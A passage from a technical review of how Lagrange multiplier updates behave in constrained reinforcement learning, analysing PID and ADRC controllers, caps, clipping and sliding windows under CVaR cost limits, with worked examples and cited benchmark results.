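The floor at zero matters when the required λ is low. Suppose the integral part is steady at 0.4 and the estimate averages exactly the limit. Any estimate more than 4 below the limit then sets λ to zero, which happens in 44 percent of batches. The floor raises negative values to zero but leaves high ones unchanged, so λ averages 0.68 instead of 0.4. The integral part would shrink to compensate, but even if it reached zero, λ would still average 0.49. The policy would be slightly too cautious, with a penalty that depends on the noise.

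In the rare-event example, an episode has a cost of 100 with probability one in 50, and the limit is 30. With K_P = 0.1, the proportional term contributes −3 to λ after a batch with no costly episodes and +7 after a batch with at least one. A single batch with no costly episodes therefore reduces λ to zero unless the integral part is above 3. Without the proportional term, this collapse takes several such batches in a row.

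How much this matters depends on where the cost gradient comes from. If it comes only from the episodes in the batch, a λ of zero does little harm when the batch is empty, because there is no cost to penalize. A costly batch gets a λ of at least 7, which the policy update can use immediately. If a critic supplies the cost gradient, the algorithm loses a useful penalty in 67 percent of iterations.

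The proportional term also doesn't correct bias in the CVaR estimate. It averages zero when the average estimate equals the limit, so the true CVaR settles where it would under the integral update alone, apart from the small effect of the floor.

### A standing penalty from the derivative term

Because the derivative term ignores falls, noise raises λ even when the true cost is constant. If the readings have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 σ. The average of its positive part is

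√2 σ/√(2π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ.

The derivative term therefore adds about 0.56σK_D to λ on average. With K_D = 0.1, that is 0.13 for the average cost and 0.71 for the CVaR.

The CVaR errors in the exponential example are not Gaussian, but the standing penalty can still be calculated exactly. The average positive part of the difference between the worst costs of two batches of 20 episodes equals the expected worst cost of 40 episodes minus that of 20. This is 10 × (1/21 + 1/22 + … + 1/40) = 6.8, so the standing penalty is 0.68.

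If the required λ is 2, the integral part can fall to 1.32 and cancel the standing penalty of 0.68. If the required λ is 0.4, the integral part cannot fall below zero, so λ averages at least 0.68. With b/a = 10, the cost then settles about 2.8 below the limit, and the agent gives up reward because of noise. Changing the batch size would change the penalty, even with the same policy and true CVaR.

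Empty batches also make the derivative term jump. In the rare-event example, a costly batch follows an empty one in 22 percent of iterations, raising the estimate by 100. With K_D = 0.1, each rise adds 10 to λ for one iteration, which averages 2.2 over all iterations.

### What smoothing removes and how much it delays

Stooke and colleagues smoothed the inputs to both terms with exponential moving averages. In each iteration, the average for the proportional term kept 95 percent of its old value and took 5 percent from the new reading. The average for the derivative term kept 90 percent of its old value, and they compared costs 15 iterations apart.

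An exponential moving average that keeps a share s of its old value at each iteration multiplies the standard deviation of independent noise by √((1 − s)/(1 + s)) and delays a steady trend by s/(1 − s) iterations. Lowering s from 0.95 to 0.9 raises the remaining noise from 16 to 23 percent of its original standard deviation and shortens the delay from 19 to 9 iterations.

In the two-variable model, the delay can remove most of the benefit of the proportional term. The next table repeats the example with a starting violation of 20 and a required λ of 2. All rows use K_I = 0.01, and the moving averages start at zero.

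| Update | Noise in the proportional part | Highest λ | Lowest cost relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral only | None | 2.68 | 3.9 below |
| K_P = 0.1, no smoothing | 1.26 | 2.00 | Never below |
| K_P = 0.1, s = 0.8 | 0.42 | 2.51 | Never below |
| K_P = 0.1, s = 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.76 | 3.1 below |

The last row has a higher peak in λ than the integral update, because the smoothed proportional part is still large when the cost reaches the limit. The lighter smoothing works better here. It removes two-thirds of the noise with a delay of only 4 iterations, while the policy takes roughly 10 to respond. A policy that responds more slowly would allow more smoothing, which may be why 0.95 worked in Safety Gym.

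Smoothing also spreads the effect of an unusual episode over many iterations without reducing the total. Suppose one awkward layout raises the CVaR estimate by 60. With K_P = 0.1 and no smoothing, λ rises by 6 for one iteration. With s = 0.95, it rises by 0.3, and the increase fades by 5 percent per iteration. The total over all iterations is still 6.

For the derivative term, smoothing first and then taking the difference over 15 iterations leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.29σ. The standing penalty falls from 0.56σK_D to 0.12σK_D, or from 7.1K_D to 1.5K_D at the CVaR noise level. Trends also become easier to detect. If the cost rises by 1 per iteration, the one-step difference averages 1 before the floor, which is small compared with the noise, while the 15-step difference averages 15. But the smoothed difference describes the trend about 16 iterations ago, so it gives little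 warning of a sudden rise.

If the code discards falls before smoothing, the average stays at 0.56σK_D, because smoothing does not change an average. Applying the floor last avoids most of the standing penalty. The settings published with the study do not specify the order of these operations, so a designer who copies the constants should check it in the code.

### Replacing the running sum with a weighted average

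Large violations early in training can build up a running sum that takes a long time to shrink. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, therefore replaced the sum with a weighted average:

I ← I + w(Δ − I), with w between 0 and 1.

If the violation is 100 in each of the first 50 iterations, the ordinary sum reaches 5,000 and contributes 50 to λ at K_I = 0.01. The weighted average cannot exceed 100, so it contributes at most 1. The effect of these violations on the average decays at a rate set by w. For independent noise and w = 0.1, the average's standard deviation is 23 percent of that of a single reading, but noise in an ordinary sum accumulates until changes in the policy offset it.

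The drawback is that the new term no longer integrates the violation. If the violation stays at y, the average approaches y and λ approaches (K_P + K_I)y. A positive λ therefore requires a continuing violation. In the two-variable model with K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, a policy that starts 20 above the limit would settle 9.5 above it. Raising K_I to 1 would reduce this to 1.7 but would also make λ more sensitive to noise.

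The printed algorithm replaces the equation's Δ − I with max(0, Δ − I), so the average can rise but never fall. With CVaR estimates, the average would gradually rise toward the highest estimate. In the rare-event example with w = 0.1, ten batches with one costly episode each would raise it from zero to 46, and the batches between them with no costly episodes would not lower it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Goal task with the Car robot and an average-cost limit of 25. With only a proportional term, the agent earned little reward, which they attributed to a lasting error. With ordinary PID, it often violated the limit and its reward was erratic. With the weighted average, it met the limit and performed well. Their critic predicts a distribution of costs, but the multiplier update uses only the mean of that distribution. This result suggests that the lasting violation can be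 small in practice, but it does not show how the method would handle an estimate from the tail.

### Results from a broader benchmark

Ji and colleagues compared PID and the integral update on many more tasks. During training, the PID agents earned similar rewards and spent less time far above the limit. But the final policies from PPO with PID met the average-cost limit on only 9 of 20 navigation tasks at the first difficulty level, compared with 14 for PPO-Lagrangian. PID met the limit on all six velocity tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian met it on five.

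Results varied widely between tasks. On the Goal task with the Point robot, PID finished with an average cost of 26.3, much closer to the limit of 25 than PPO-Lagrangian's 37.6. With the Car robot, PID finished at 61.7 and PPO-Lagrangian at 9.8. Steadier training therefore doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets the limit, at least when many tasks share one set of gains.

They warn that a large K_D makes λ too sensitive to noise and can cause instability, while a small K_D may make λ respond too slowly. They also warn that a large K_I can make λ overreact to old errors. The warning about K_D matters most under a CVaR limit, because CVaR estimates are noisier.

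### A controller that estimates disturbances

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, adapted active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). This method treats everything that moves the cost unexpectedly as one disturbance, estimates it from recent costs, and adjusts λ to cancel it. It also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target r, which starts at the current cost and approaches the limit smoothly. If the starting cost is x₀, its initial slope is v₀ and the tightening speed is c, the target after t iterations is

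r = d + (x₀ − d)e^(−ct) + (v₀ + c(x₀ − d)) t e^(−ct).

With a starting cost of 60, no initial slope, a limit of 25 and c = 0.1, the target falls to 50.8 after 10 iterations, 32.0 after 30 and 26.4 after 50. Early in training, λ therefore responds to a small gap between the cost and the target instead of the full violation of 35.

The complete update is a PID rule applied to the gap between the cost and r, minus the target's acceleration. Its gains depend on two tuning constants, k_p and k_d, and on the speed ω of the disturbance estimate:

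- K_P = k_p + ωk_d
- K_I = ωk_p
- K_D = k_d + ω

With their defaults of k_p = 0.1 and k_d = 0.01, setting ω = 1 gives K_P = 0.11, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 1.01. (The printed algorithm uses ω + k_p for K_D, which would make it 1.1.) This K_D is about 100 times the 0.01 in their PID baseline. At the CVaR noise level, the derivative term would add about 7 to λ before smoothing if the code discards decreases.

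The method sets ω automatically, partly from the largest observed ratio between the change in the cost's acceleration and the change in the cost. This could cause more trouble when the readings are noisy. Suppose four CVaR estimates are 40, 52, 31 and 45. The second differences, which measure acceleration, are −33 and 35. The acceleration therefore changes by 68 while the cost changes by 14, a ratio of 4.9. Taken literally, the formula for the lower bound on ω then gives (4.9 − 0.1)/0.01 = 480. Making all the noise ten times smaller would not change the ratio, so average costs can have the same problem. Smoothing and an upper limit on λ would hide part of the effect.

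If the starting slope v₀ is calculated from two CVaR estimates, its standard deviation is about 18. The target multiplies v₀ by t e^(−ct), which peaks at 3.7 after 10 iterations when c = 0.1, so the target could easily be off by 66. Setting v₀ to zero removes this error.

Zhang and colleagues ran the methods with a limit of 25 on average cost. The table gives the share of training spent violating that limit and the average cost for PPO, over five seeds.

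| Task | Integral | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, Car robot | 68%, cost 43.4 | 62%, cost 33.7 | 42%, cost 29.2 |
| Goal, Racecar robot | 81%, cost 54.2 | 72%, cost 49.0 | 47%, cost 30.1 |

On the second task, the standard deviations across seeds were 25 percentage points for PID and 22 for ADRC, so the gap between the two methods is about 1.7 standard errors. ADRC also did better with other learning algorithms, but with DDPG, an off-policy method, the violation rates on this task were 72 percent for PID and 68 percent for ADRC.

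The moving target accounts for much of the improvement. Removing it in an ablation with PPO on the Racecar task raised the violation rate from 33 to 65 percent. The controller gains still needed tuning. Increasing the proportional gain k_p from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20 to 70 percent, although every value did better than the PID baseline. A method with a CVaR limit could use a moving target without the rest of the controller, which would avoid the high derivative gain.

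### The closest comparison with a CVaR limit

These experiments provide evidence that proportional and derivative terms can steady training under an average-cost limit, but none of them used a CVaR estimate as the input to a PID update. The larger jitter, standing penalty and sudden collapses under a CVaR limit are predictions from the models, and the advice to smooth lightly is also based on those models.

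*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a direct test. It compares a PID update on average cost with a Lagrangian method that uses a CVaR estimate. The paper's own method, Sauté, adds the episode's remaining cost budget to the state and penalizes the agent once the budget runs out. The comparison used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that also limits the size of each policy update. The PID gains were K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, and the CVaR method averaged cost over the worst 1 percent of episodes.

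| Task and method | Average cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, integral update on average cost | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| Point Goal, PID update on average cost | 18.2 | 52 | 60 |
| Point Goal, CVaR method | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
| Car Goal, integral update on average cost | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Car Goal, PID update on average cost | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Car Goal, CVaR method | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |

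These costs were measured during training, not in separate tests of the final policies. On both tasks, PID slightly lowered the average cost but raised the 99 percent quantile. The CVaR method greatly reduced both measures, and its task score matched PID's on Point Goal (2.90) and was somewhat lower on Car Goal (2.72 against 2.91). Sootla and colleagues found that PID made training somewhat more stable, but that its final performance was similar to that of the integral update, even after considerable tuning.

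The comparison reflects the choice of limit more than the update rule. The experimenters set the limit at the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so a multiplier based on average cost had little to correct. The same limit was strict when applied to the worst 1 percent of episodes. The hazard was also in a fixed place near the goal, so a route around it was easier to learn than in the usual randomized layouts.

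The results were different on Reacher, where a robot arm has to avoid an unsafe region. The limit was 10, and the 99 percent quantile was 10.9 for PID, 14.9 for the integral update and 17.4 for the CVaR method. None of the Lagrangian methods converged on this task, so the ranking is weak evidence.

The CVaR estimator may have contributed to the difficulty. For a tail of 1 percent, the printed formula divides by zero when a batch has fewer than 100 episodes, so the code must handle small batches differently. If it uses the worst episode, the estimate is as noisy as in the exponential example and represents a tail much larger than 1 percent. A proportional term would pass that noise directly into λ, and the Reacher results do not show whether the extra damping would justify the added noise.

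## Limiting the update: projection, caps, clipping and rescaling

Implementations of PPO-Lagrangian usually bound λ, each change in λ, or the policy's response to λ. These bounds look similar in code but act at different points in the training loop. With a CVaR estimate, one of them can make λ fall while the policy violates its limit.

| Operation | Rule | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Projection at zero | Replace a negative λ with zero | The lowest penalty |
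| Cap | Replace a λ above λ_max with λ_max | The highest penalty |
| Clipping the violation | Move the measured violation into the range from −c to c | The change in λ per iteration |
| Clipping the policy loss | Ignore changes in an action's probability beyond a set proportion | The policy's movement per iteration |
| Rescaling | Divide the policy objective by 1 + λ | The size of the policy's gradient |

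The calculations in this section are illustrations, not training results. They use K_I = 0.01.

### The floor at zero

When a policy is safely below its limit, λ should fall to zero and stay there. Noise prevents this because a noisy estimate above the limit raises λ, while low estimates cannot push it below zero.

Suppose the estimate averages m below the limit, its noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the cost does not respond to λ. In each iteration, the downward drift reduces the average of λ² by 2K_I m times the average λ, and the noise adds about K_I²σ². In the long run these changes balance, so

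average λ ≈ K_I σ² / (2m).

With a CVaR limit of 40, a slack of 5, and the noise of 12.6 from the exponential example with 20 episodes, the formula gives an average λ of 0.16. With an average-cost limit of 10, the same percentage slack (1.25), and noise of 2.2, it gives 0.02. The formula is an upper bound and is close to the exact average only when the slack m is small compared with the noise σ. With Gaussian noise, the exact averages are about 0.10 and 0.01.

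The agent is therefore penalized because of noise in the estimate, even though its policy is already safe. In the two-variable model, a λ of 0.10 eventually lowers the cost by 1. The lower cost widens the slack and reduces λ slightly, so the penalty would be smaller in a real training run. A CVaR constraint still needs the floor, but a small positive λ is weak evidence that the constraint is affecting the policy.

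The floor can also delay Adam's response to a violation. OmniSafe's code clamps λ to its allowed range after each optimizer step but doesn't reset the optimizer's state. In the rare-event example, where one episode in 50 costs 100 and the limit is 30, a long run of batches without a costly episode brings Adam's running average of violations to −30. A costly batch, with a violation of 70, then moves the average to 0.9 × (−30) + 0.1 × 70 = −20. This is still negative, so λ stays at zero. The average becomes positive only after four costly batches in a row, whereas the plain integral update raises λ by 0.70 after the first.

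### Caps and violations they leave in place

A cap keeps the multiplier from growing without bound. In the earlier example, where the limit is unreachable and λ rises by 0.10 per iteration, a multiplier that starts at zero reaches a cap of 10 after 100 iterations and stops rising.

A cap on λ also limits the effect of a single extreme episode. Suppose a robot spends a whole episode in a hazard zone, which makes the CVaR estimate 1,000 when the limit is 40. The update then adds 9.6 to λ. If λ was 2 and later estimates average 10 below the limit, λ takes 96 iterations to return to 2 without a cap, and 30 if it is capped at 5.

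Chow and colleagues need the cap for their convergence proof, partly because λ multiplies the noise in the threshold and policy updates. The main danger they describe is that λ can reach λ_max while the CVaR is still above the limit. Each update would then raise λ, but the cap returns it to λ_max. The algorithm is stuck at what they call a spurious fixed point, where the policy isn't guaranteed to meet the limit. Their algorithm then doubles λ_max and continues training.

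In the two-variable model, raising λ by 1 lowers the cost by 10. If meeting the limit requires a λ of 2 but λ is capped at 1.5, the cost settles 5 above the limit. A plot of λ would be flat at the cap, which is easy to mistake for convergence.

The right cap depends on the scale of the rewards. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the required λ by 10. A cap of 5 is ample if the required λ is 2, but far too low if this scaling raises it to 20. The cost curves that Spoor and colleagues measured at fixed values of λ also differ between tasks, so a cap that works on one task may bind on another. A few runs with λ frozen give a rough estimate of the required value.

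A cap on λ can weaken the constraint even when it is above the required λ. The cap needs to be further above that value for CVaR limits because λ rises in larger jumps. In the rare-event example, each costly batch adds 0.70 to λ. If λ is 0.8 and the cap is 1, the cap removes 0.50 of that rise, which has the same effect as lowering the batch's estimate by 50. If this happened once in 20 iterations, the average estimate would settle at 32.5 instead of 30, and the true CVaR at 38.9 instead of 35.4.

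Several common implementations have no cap unless the user adds one. OmniSafe's integral update has an optional cap that is off by default. The PID rule from Stooke et al. has no cap, and FSRL's projection function removes only negative values.

### A running sum that outgrows the cap

Capping λ in a PID update creates a further problem if the code doesn't also limit the running sum of violations, because the sum can keep growing after λ reaches the cap. Suppose the cap is 10, the integral gain is 0.01, the proportional and derivative gains are zero, and the cost stays 20 above the limit for 200 iterations. λ reaches 10 after 50 iterations, but the sum grows to 4,000 by the end, which makes the integral term 40.

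If the cost then drops to 10 below the limit, the sum falls by 10 per iteration. λ stays at the cap until the sum reaches 1,000, which takes 300 iterations. During that time, the agent receives the maximum penalty even though its policy is already safe. An integral update that stores the capped λ instead of the sum avoids this delay, because λ falls by 0.10 in the first iteration below the limit.

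Control engineers call this problem integrator windup, and they prevent it by limiting the integral term. OpenMV's *pid*, a controller module for programmable cameras, has a setting its documentation calls an "anti-windup limit", which keeps the integral term between equal negative and positive bounds. For a multiplier, the sum should instead stay between 0 and λ_max/K_I, which is 1,000 in this example. The final λ still needs its own cap, because the proportional and derivative terms can push it above λ_max.

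OmniSafe's PID multiplier lets users set a maximum penalty, but they should check in the code whether the running sum is also capped. A cap on the sum matters more for CVaR, because one extreme estimate can add hundreds to it. With a CVaR limit of 40, an estimate of 1,000 adds 960, nearly enough to fill the sum's range.

### Clipping the measured violation

Clipping the violation limits how much an extreme estimate can change λ in one update, without limiting λ itself. If the estimates are skewed, clipping can also reverse the direction in which λ moves.

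In the rare-event example, the true CVaR is 40 and the limit is 30. The measured violation is −30 in 66.8 percent of batches and +70 in the rest, so the average change in λ is

K_I × (0.332 × 70 − 0.668 × 30) = +3.2K_I.

If the code clips violations at ±30, the +70 becomes +30 and the −30 stays the same. The average change becomes

K_I × (0.332 × 30 − 0.668 × 30) = −10K_I.

At K_I = 0.01, λ now falls by about 0.10 per iteration, even though the policy is 10 over its limit. A λ of 1 would reach zero in roughly ten iterations. The next table shows the point at which λ stops drifting for different clips.

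| Clip | Average change in λ at a true CVaR of 40 | True CVaR at which the drift stops |
|---|---|---|
| None, or ±70 | +3.2K_I | 35.4 |
| ±50 | −3.4K_I | 46.5 |
| ±30 | −10K_I | 68.1 |
| ±10 | −3.4K_I | 68.1 |

With clipping at ±30 or tighter, every update has the same size and only its sign varies. The multiplier then stops drifting when half the batches contain a costly episode, regardless of how much those episodes cost.

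A designer can introduce this error by accident. Training code often clips the gradients of neural networks to a small maximum norm, such as 1. The gradient for λ is the violation, in units of episode cost. If the code clips this gradient in the same way, violations of +70 and −30 become +1 and −1. OmniSafe avoids this by giving λ its own optimizer and using the raw violation to update it.

Clipping is harmless if estimates from a policy near the limit rarely reach the clip, or if their errors are symmetric, so that clipping removes equal amounts from both sides. Estimates of average cost nearly meet both conditions. If their noise has a standard deviation of 2.2, a clip at ±10 is about 4.5 standard deviations from zero, so it affects only the large violations early in training. A violation of 60 would raise λ by 0.10 instead of 0.60. The initial correction would be slower, but λ would settle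 at the same value.

The exponential example falls between these cases. With a limit of 40, a very tight clip raises the true CVaR from 44.4 to 47.3, because λ then settles where the median of the estimates, rather than their mean, equals the limit. Clipping is therefore a poor default for CVaR, and it does more harm when costly episodes are rarer and their costs are larger.

Saving the clipped part for later updates can limit jumps without losing this information. In the rare-event example, a violation of 70 would contribute 30 immediately and carry 40 forward. If the next two batches contain no costly episode, the first contributes 40 − 30 = 10 and the second contributes −30. The total is 10, the same as without clipping, but λ never changes by more than 0.30 in one iteration. This suggestion is untested, and the delay could add to oscillation.

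### Why Adam's rescaling is different

Adam also reduces large steps, but it does so by dividing each violation by the root mean square of past violations, which is 47 in the rare-event example. Without Adam's averaging of recent gradients, a learning rate of 0.035 means that the violation of +70 would raise λ by 0.052 and the violation of −30 would lower it by 0.022. The rise is still 2.3 times as large as the fall, so λ drifts upward, whereas clipping at ±30 makes the two equal.

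The difference depends on how slowly Adam updates its average of squares. By default, a new violation has a weight of only 0.001 in that average, so both kinds of batch have nearly the same divisor. If the weight were 0.1, a costly batch after a long run of empty ones would increase its own divisor from 30 to 36. Its step would then be only 1.9 times the size of the preceding ones, which is a mild form of clipping. Adam's default setting for the squares is therefore safer for CVaR than a faster one, although its memory of past violations can still delay recovery from zero.

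### Clipping the cost term in the policy loss

PPO's clipping rule acts on the policy, so applying it to the cost does not change the signal that λ receives. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) does this for a four-legged robot that follows velocity commands. The constraint keeps the average return of the worst episodes above a level β, so a low return counts as a high cost.

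Let S be the amount by which an episode's return falls short of the threshold η, or zero if it does not. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. The policy loss adds the penalty

(λ/ε) × average of min(rS, (1 + δ)S),

where δ sets the clipping range. Zeng and Dixit update η and λ from the unclipped gradients. If their limit were fixed, λ would therefore settle where it would without clipping, provided that the policy can still reach that point.

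They use PPO with a critic because gradients from whole episodes are very noisy. They clip the cost term as well, because large policy steps can ruin performance and a small ε magnifies the penalty from extreme episodes. They also cut episodes short and use the critic to predict the rest of the return, because waiting for complete episodes wastes time when thousands of simulations run in parallel.

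The formula as printed limits changes to the policy in only one direction. The penalty stops changing when r rises above 1 + δ, but it continues to fall as r drops below 1. With S = 20, λ = 0.4, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the penalty is 160 at r = 1, 128 at r = 0.8 and 80 at r = 0.5, so training can reduce the action's probability by well over 20 percent. Using max(rS, (1 − δ)S) instead would hold the penalty at 128 once r fell below 0.8. Neither version shrinks the first gradient step on a batch, because r starts at 1.

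In training with ε = 0.25 and ten runs per method, Zeng and Dixit's method learned more slowly than PPO at first but reached a similar return. CPPO was unstable and slower to converge, but it lacks both the clipping and the shortened episodes, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

The trained policies were more robust than PPO's in several new conditions. With ε = 0.05, the average return and the CVaR were nearly twice those of PPO when the simulation added drifting sensor noise or delayed the joint commands. PPO did better on a 20-degree slope and under changes to the joint controllers. On a real robot walking over turf with hidden obstacles, the success rates were 85 percent for ε = 0.05, 60 percent for ε = 0.25 and 55 percent for PPO. On a ramp, they were 55, 70 and 30 percent. These results support training for the tail more than they support the clip.

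The experiments provide limited evidence about small batches and fixed limits. They used 2,048 simulated robots training in parallel, so a tail fraction of 0.25 contains about 500 trajectories, compared with one episode in a batch of 20 at ε = 0.05. The limit β also followed a moving average of the policy's own VaR. As with CPPO's moving limit, a policy that stops improving then appears to violate the constraint, and λ climbs toward its cap. In the exponential cost example, CVaR exceeds VaR by 10, which would take λ from zero to a cap of 5 in 50 iterations.

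The shortened episodes could also leave part of the tail out of the CVaR estimate, because a critic normally predicts an average. If the rest of an episode costs 100 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, an accurate critic predicts 5 every time, so the estimate never includes the outcomes that cost 100. Clipping the policy loss is reasonable under a CVaR limit, but the estimate for λ should come from complete episodes where possible.

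### A squared penalty in a multiplier network

The augmented Lagrangian, which Wu and colleagues also used, steadies the policy without restricting its steps. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an augmented Lagrangian to train a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier. Ordinary updates to such a network oscillate badly because a correction in one state also changes the multipliers of similar states.

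Let F(x) be the predicted violation from state x and ρ the strength of the squared penalty. The effective multiplier in the policy update has the same form as before,

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

but here it also serves as a training target for the network. With λ(x) = 0.5, F(x) = 0.2 and ρ = 2, for example, the network learns to output 0.9. Direct gradient ascent on the network's weights would change the output by an amount that also depends on the network's internal slopes. The algorithm multiplies ρ by 1.01 whenever the overall violation exceeds 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

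On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, the method combined high returns with low costs more consistently than the alternatives. An ordinary scalar multiplier and a standard multiplier network oscillated strongly. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian reduced the oscillations but often lowered the return as well. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the training target with gradient ascent and kept the squared penalty, the oscillations increased.

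That last result matters less for a single λ, because no network distorts its update. Setting a scalar directly to its target is the same as the integral update with K_I = ρ. The squared penalty also applies to a single λ, but under a CVaR limit it acts on the policy much like a proportional term with gain ρ. With ρ = 5 and a noise level of 12.6, the effective multiplier would have noise of 63 before the floor at zero is applied.

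Such a large ρ could work in the experiments because they used a very different signal. Critics predicted the expected discounted cost from each state, and the algorithm compared this prediction with a tolerance of 0.1. A designer who adds a squared penalty to a CVaR constraint therefore needs a much smaller ρ, and the experiments give no direct evidence that the stability would carry over.

### Dividing the objective by 1 + λ

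Stooke and colleagues divide the policy objective by 1 + λ because a large λ can otherwise produce destabilizing changes in the policy. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian code does the same. It first updates λ from the unscaled average episode cost, then gives each action the score

(reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ).

For the shortcut in the first section, with a reward advantage of 0.50 and a cost advantage of 1.20, the score at λ = 10 is −11.5 before the division and −1.05 after it. The division never changes the sign, so it does not affect whether PPO makes an action more or less likely. It also doesn't change the best policy for each λ, so λ should settle at the same value. If the code later rescales the combined scores to a standard deviation of 1, the division has no effect.

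Dividing the objective by 1 + λ reduces the effect of upward jumps in λ but does little to reduce the effect of a fall to zero. A jump from 2 to 9 raises the cost's share of the objective from 67 to 90 percent, while a fall from 2 to 0 removes the cost from the objective entirely.

Under a CVaR limit, individual tail episodes can also keep large weights after the division. The CVaR formula divides their excess costs by ε, so the weight on each excess is λ/(ε(1 + λ)). At ε = 0.05 and λ = 2, this is 13.3, and it approaches 20 as λ grows. With an average-cost limit, the corresponding weight never exceeds 1. The division is still useful for CVaR, but it needs to be combined with the policy clip.

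Stooke and colleagues also tested a stronger form of rescaling, which gives the cost gradient the same length as the reward gradient, so that the two have equal influence at λ = 1. When they multiplied or divided the rewards by 10, training with this method was almost identical, whereas without it the required λ changed with the rewards. This rescaling could make it easier to reuse a cap or step size across tasks.

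A noisy CVaR gradient weakens this advantage because noise makes the measured gradient longer. Tangri and Calliess proved that the gradient's relative variance is at least 0.95 with 20 episodes and ε = 0.05. At that bound, the typical measured length is about 1.4 times the true one. The method would then give the cost roughly 30 percent too little weight, and λ would have to rise to compensate. If the cost gradient comes only from tail episodes and a batch has no costs, the gradient's length is zero and the ratio is undefined. The code would need a minimum length or an average over several batches.

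## Feeding the multiplier a steadier signal

Caps, clips and rescaling act on a noisy estimate after the algorithm has computed it. A designer can also improve the estimate itself by using more episodes, relying on a critic, or constraining something easier to measure than the CVaR. The calculations below illustrate these options with the earlier examples. In the exponential example, the average cost is 10 and the true CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 40. In the rare-event example, one episode in 50 costs 100 and the limit is 30.

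### Larger batches and sliding windows

Collecting 200 episodes per iteration instead of 20 raises the number of tail episodes from 1 to 10. In the exponential example, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 12.6 to 4.4, and the estimate is too low by an average of 0.5 instead of 4.0. All the episodes come from the current policy, so the estimate is up to date. However, if episodes last 1,000 steps, 10 million steps then allow 50 iterations instead of 500.

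A sliding window also provides ten tail episodes, without extra data. In each iteration, the algorithm pools and sorts the costs from the last ten batches of 20 episodes. The oldest episodes come from the policy of nine iterations ago, and the average episode is 4.5 iterations old.

The delay is shorter when costs rise than when they fall, because high-cost batches make up most of the tail. If all costs double at once and the true CVaR jumps from 40 to 80, the CVaR of the pooled distribution after five new batches is 67, about two-thirds of the way to the new value. If costs halve instead and the true CVaR drops from 80 to 40, the pooled value after five new batches is also 67, only a third of the way down. It is still 47 when one old batch remains. With a window, the penalty therefore falls more slowly than it rises, which is usually the safer error.

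The delay also makes oscillation more likely. In the two-variable model with a = 0.1 and b = 1, a ten-batch window lowers the step size at which oscillation begins from 0.0025 to 0.0020. The step size at which the swings start to grow falls much further, from 0.1 to 0.021.

The window does little to reduce the long-run noise in λ. Successive readings share nine-tenths of their episodes, so their errors are almost the same. Like smoothing, the window spreads the effect of an unlucky batch over several updates without reducing its total effect. At K_I = 0.001, the jitter in the cost is about 0.9 with single batches and about 1.0 with the window. Waiting for ten batches and then making one update with a step ten times as large gives much the same result. The integral update already averages over time, and averaging its input first adds no information.

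A window does help with errors that do not average out. It removes most of the downward bias, so λ settles where the CVaR is nearly right. It also steadies the proportional term of a PID update, which uses each reading directly. At K_P = 0.1, the window reduces the noise this term adds to λ from 1.26 to 0.44, but it also introduces the delay described above.

The biggest gain is in the rare-event example. With single batches of 20 episodes, 67 percent of updates lower λ even though the true CVaR is 40. With a window of 200 episodes, each costly episode adds 10 to the estimate, so λ falls only if the window contains two or fewer, which happens in 24 percent of updates. The windowed estimate is also higher with three costly episodes than with one, whereas a batch of 20 gives the same estimate for both at ε = 0.05.

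### A sliding window in SL-SAC

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (SL-SAC) computes CVaR over a sliding window of recent episode costs. The method is off-policy, so its results do not carry over directly to PPO. It updates the policy every second time step, so a 1,000-step episode spans about 500 policy updates.

The paper does not state how many episodes the window holds, so a reader cannot work out how many episodes are in the tail or how long the delay is.

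Anyone copying the update also needs to know how often it runs. SL-SAC keeps λ fixed during a 100,000-step warm-up, then updates it at every time step, although the window changes only when an episode ends. In a 1,000-step episode, it therefore applies the same violation to λ about 1,000 times. With a step size of 0.01, a violation of 10 would add 100 to λ during one episode, whereas a single update per batch would add 0.1.

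The main experiments used ε = 0.5, which averages the worst half of the episodes and is much easier to measure than the worst 5 percent. In the exponential example with 20 episodes, the CVaR at ε = 0.5 is 16.9 and its estimate has a standard deviation of 3.9, or 23 percent of the CVaR. That ratio is 22 percent for the average cost and 32 percent for the CVaR at ε = 0.05.

An ablation compared ε = 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 1 means the ordinary average. Smaller values gave lower average costs during training and similar rewards, while runs at ε = 1 often oscillated around the limit or exceeded it. Every run used the same limit, so a smaller ε also made the constraint stricter. The accompanying theory likewise proves that the CVaR of a window gives a violation at least as large as the window's average does. This follows from the definition of CVaR and does not make it a more accurate signal.

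SL-SAC had an average cost below the limit of 25 on all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks and the lowest average cost on seven, including one tie. The experiment used five seeds with 30 evaluation episodes each, and the reported costs are averages, not the CVaR of the final policies. In a driving simulator with a cost limit of 0.1, SL-SAC had lower costs than the alternatives, but no method met the limit.

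### Why not use the critic's estimate?

A critic that predicts the distribution of future costs can estimate the CVaR without waiting for new tail episodes. SL-SAC has such a critic but does not use it to update λ. If the critic underestimated the tail early in training, λ would stay too low and the policy would keep violating the limit.

The SL-SAC paper also bounds the critic's error. Let δ be the root mean square error of the predicted quantiles, averaged over the whole distribution. The error in the CVaR is then at most

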